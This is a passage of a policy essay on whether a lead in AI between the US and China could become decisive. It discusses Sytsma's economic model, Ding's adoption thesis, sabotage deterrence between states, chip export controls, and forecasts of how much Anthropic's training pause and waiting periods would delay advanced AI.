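| Development flywheel | 0.040 against 0.810 | 0.020 against 0.090 | The gap grows enormously |

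In the "stable gap" future, only a shortage of hardware keeps the leader from using its AI widely enough to pull away from the follower.

### What the simulations add

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing the parameters at random from wide ranges. About 21% of the runs converged, and 51% reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. With a gap that large, the leader could spend more on hardware in one year than the follower earns in ten. The other 28% diverged so slowly that the leader ended up only about 30% richer on average, which few people would call decisive.

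These shares depend heavily on the ranges. Sytsma drew $\lambda_x$ uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. Those runs made up 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached a hundredfold gap. Roughly 78% of the runs with an explosion reached that gap, compared with only 5% or 6% of those without one. The upper limit of 0.5 is itself a guess that assumes, among other things, that the follower cannot obtain a quarter of the speed-up from automated research.

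The model is therefore better evidence of how a lead could grow than of how likely it is to grow. In the model, a lead could grow without an intelligence explosion, but it would usually grow slowly. The model also leaves out allies and other countries that might trade with both sides. Sytsma concedes that if followers tried harder as they fell further behind, the gap could become very large but remain finite, rather than growing without limit.

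Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest response, which slowed the leader's research and restricted its supply of hardware, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion but only 12% of those with one. Limiting where the leader could sell and use its AI was much less effective. Earlier responses worked better, which is bad for stability because it gives the follower a reason to act while it is still unsure whether it needs to.

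### Adoption may matter more than being first

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that states have gained power from new technologies mostly by using them widely rather than by inventing them first or dominating the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead economically by spreading machine-based manufacturing through many industries. A century later, Japan did very well in consumer electronics and memory chips, while the United States put computers to use across more of its economy. Ding attributes the difference largely to how many ordinary engineers a country trained and how well they were connected to researchers.

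Sytsma's income equation allows for the same thing, because it adds the gaps in quality and deployment. Suppose investors respond quickly, and a follower's technology is 20% less effective but AI gives it 30% more effective labor per person. The follower is then 4% richer, since $0.8 \times 1.3 = 1.04$. In a summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma writes that China has shown it can deploy technology and build infrastructure on a large scale, so it might gain an advantage without the best models.

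In Ding's cases, adoption took decades and other countries eventually caught up, whereas in Sytsma's model, wide use can make a lead permanent. AI may spread faster than machine tools did if it can do some of the work that the engineers in Ding's cases did.

Ding's argument is about long-run economic power and is of little use for analyzing a crisis. A state that could disable its rival's power grid this year would have an advantage even if its own offices and factories hardly used AI. But the advantage would probably be temporary, and the rival might still have nuclear weapons.

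### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang start from the opposite assumption, that a rival's advance is the danger. They reason that a state would see a rival close to superintelligence as a threat to its survival, because the rival might use the AI to dominate everyone or lose control of it. The threatened state would therefore sabotage the project. It could start with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and bomb the data centers as a last resort. If every state expects this, none should make a bid for dominance. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, and think that something like it already exists.

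"Superintelligence Strategy" suggests that states keep the standoff stable by making clear how they would escalate, building data centers away from cities, and letting each other see enough to avoid false alarms.

Whether the threat is believable depends on the earlier question of whether a lead can become permanent. Let $p$ be the chance that the rival's project would otherwise give it a decisive advantage, $L$ the resulting loss, $q$ the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and $C$ the expected cost of the sabotage, including retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile if

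$$q\,p\,L > C$$

Suppose a state would lose ten times as much from a rival's decisive advantage ($L$) as from the consequences of sabotaging that rival ($C$), and sabotage works half the time. Sabotage would then be worthwhile only if the state thought the chance of a decisive advantage was above 20%. A government that expects to catch up in six months, as followers often have so far, would not risk sabotage.

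It is hard to judge $p$ from outside. A nuclear test leaves fallout that other states can collect, but no comparable signal shows that a project is close to superintelligence. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it, and much of what speeds up AI research happens in software. A government might therefore attack too late, or attack a project that was never close.

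The threat also differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A nuclear state promises to retaliate after an attack, so it can wait to see whether one comes. Under the sabotage plan, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, which rewards moving early. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted that such a standoff would be stable.

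Finally, each side would have to leave its data centers open to attack, though it has good reason to bury, disperse or defend them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stay vulnerable in their 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. But each could count the other's radars and interceptors, which are much easier to see than a well-defended computer network.

Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that states may resort to sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so it is better to agree on rules beforehand. That is a fair argument for hotlines and clear warnings, but a weaker one for relying on the threat of sabotage to keep the peace.

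### "As large of a lead as possible"

American policy has also prioritized the relative lead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies. He said it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational ones such as advanced chips. Three weeks later the government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.

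No level of capability is enough when the goal is to stay ahead of a rival. That goal makes sense if AI is a contest or if a lead can become permanent. If neither is true, pursuing it costs money and gives the rival a reason to race without making anyone safer.

The controls have changed several times since then. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, says that the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system in January 2025 and that the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce it. In January 2026 the government began considering, case by case, applications to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from the same chip family in the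 quarter that ended on 25 October. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

A new rule that took effect on 19 November requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that the seller knows will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is roughly the capacity of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using rented computers abroad to get around limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also requires licenses for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the commerce secretary thinks chips sold there are especially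 likely to end up elsewhere.

The same rule abolished the 2025 export-control category for AI model parameters. The government is therefore trying to limit who can train and run advanced models on American chips, but has formally dropped an attempt to control the models themselves.

Sytsma thinks that controls meant to keep China from the frontier may be necessary but are not sufficient, because a lead can also come from deployment and hardware. Chip controls do affect hardware, and their effect could be large in the "stable gap" future. Hardware limits how far the leader's deployment can get ahead of the follower's, so controls that widen the hardware gap loosen that limit, at least for a while, and could turn a bounded lead into a growing one. American officials might welcome this, but Chinese officials who expected it would have a stronger reason to consider sabotage. The United States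 therefore can't pursue the largest possible lead and also count on the sabotage standoff to remain stable.

Chip controls are only part of the policy. Chow reports that officials in Washington were also debating in July how tightly to restrict access to the best American models, whether to limit Chinese open-weight models in the United States, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. The last aim fits Ding's view, although selling AI abroad is different from using it well at home.

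### What happens when a leader slows down

A leader can also use some of its lead to be more cautious. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei announces that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the large training run, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted time to better secure the model's parameters and improve its alignment, and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

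The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, expect the delay to have very little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median estimate of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The main reason is that Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company should have better methods for the run by January. If the forecast is right, Anthropic probably gave up much less than six weeks of its technical lead, and everyone else gained correspondingly little time.

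The forecast also matters for sabotage. If stopping a large training run for six weeks sets a developer back by only days, a saboteur who only interrupted a run would gain about that much time. To gain months, the saboteur would also have to disrupt the experiments, which would take a much larger and more dangerous attack.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei proposes that the law require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland forecast the effect on two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to forecast the effect on superintelligence.

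| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Waiting helps more than the training delay does because it applies to every new model, and each model would otherwise have helped build the next. Gould and Bostock explain that the gains are still small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from one model of a process that nobody has observed, so the comparison between measures is more reliable than the number of days.

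A country that slows down alone can gain at most about as much time as its lead, because other developers can keep going until they catch up. It might gain somewhat more if followers train on its output, since they may slow down too. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The upper end of his estimate of the American lead, 12 months, would barely cover the low end of that range.

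*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by more than a thousand employees of AI companies, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace together.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for keeping export controls while coordinating with China on safety. Amodei opposes a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but admits that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Amodei praises a hotline that lets the United States and China report AI incidents to each other as a small step towards stability. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a similar line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

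Lifland thinks the world needs many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead could allow. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.
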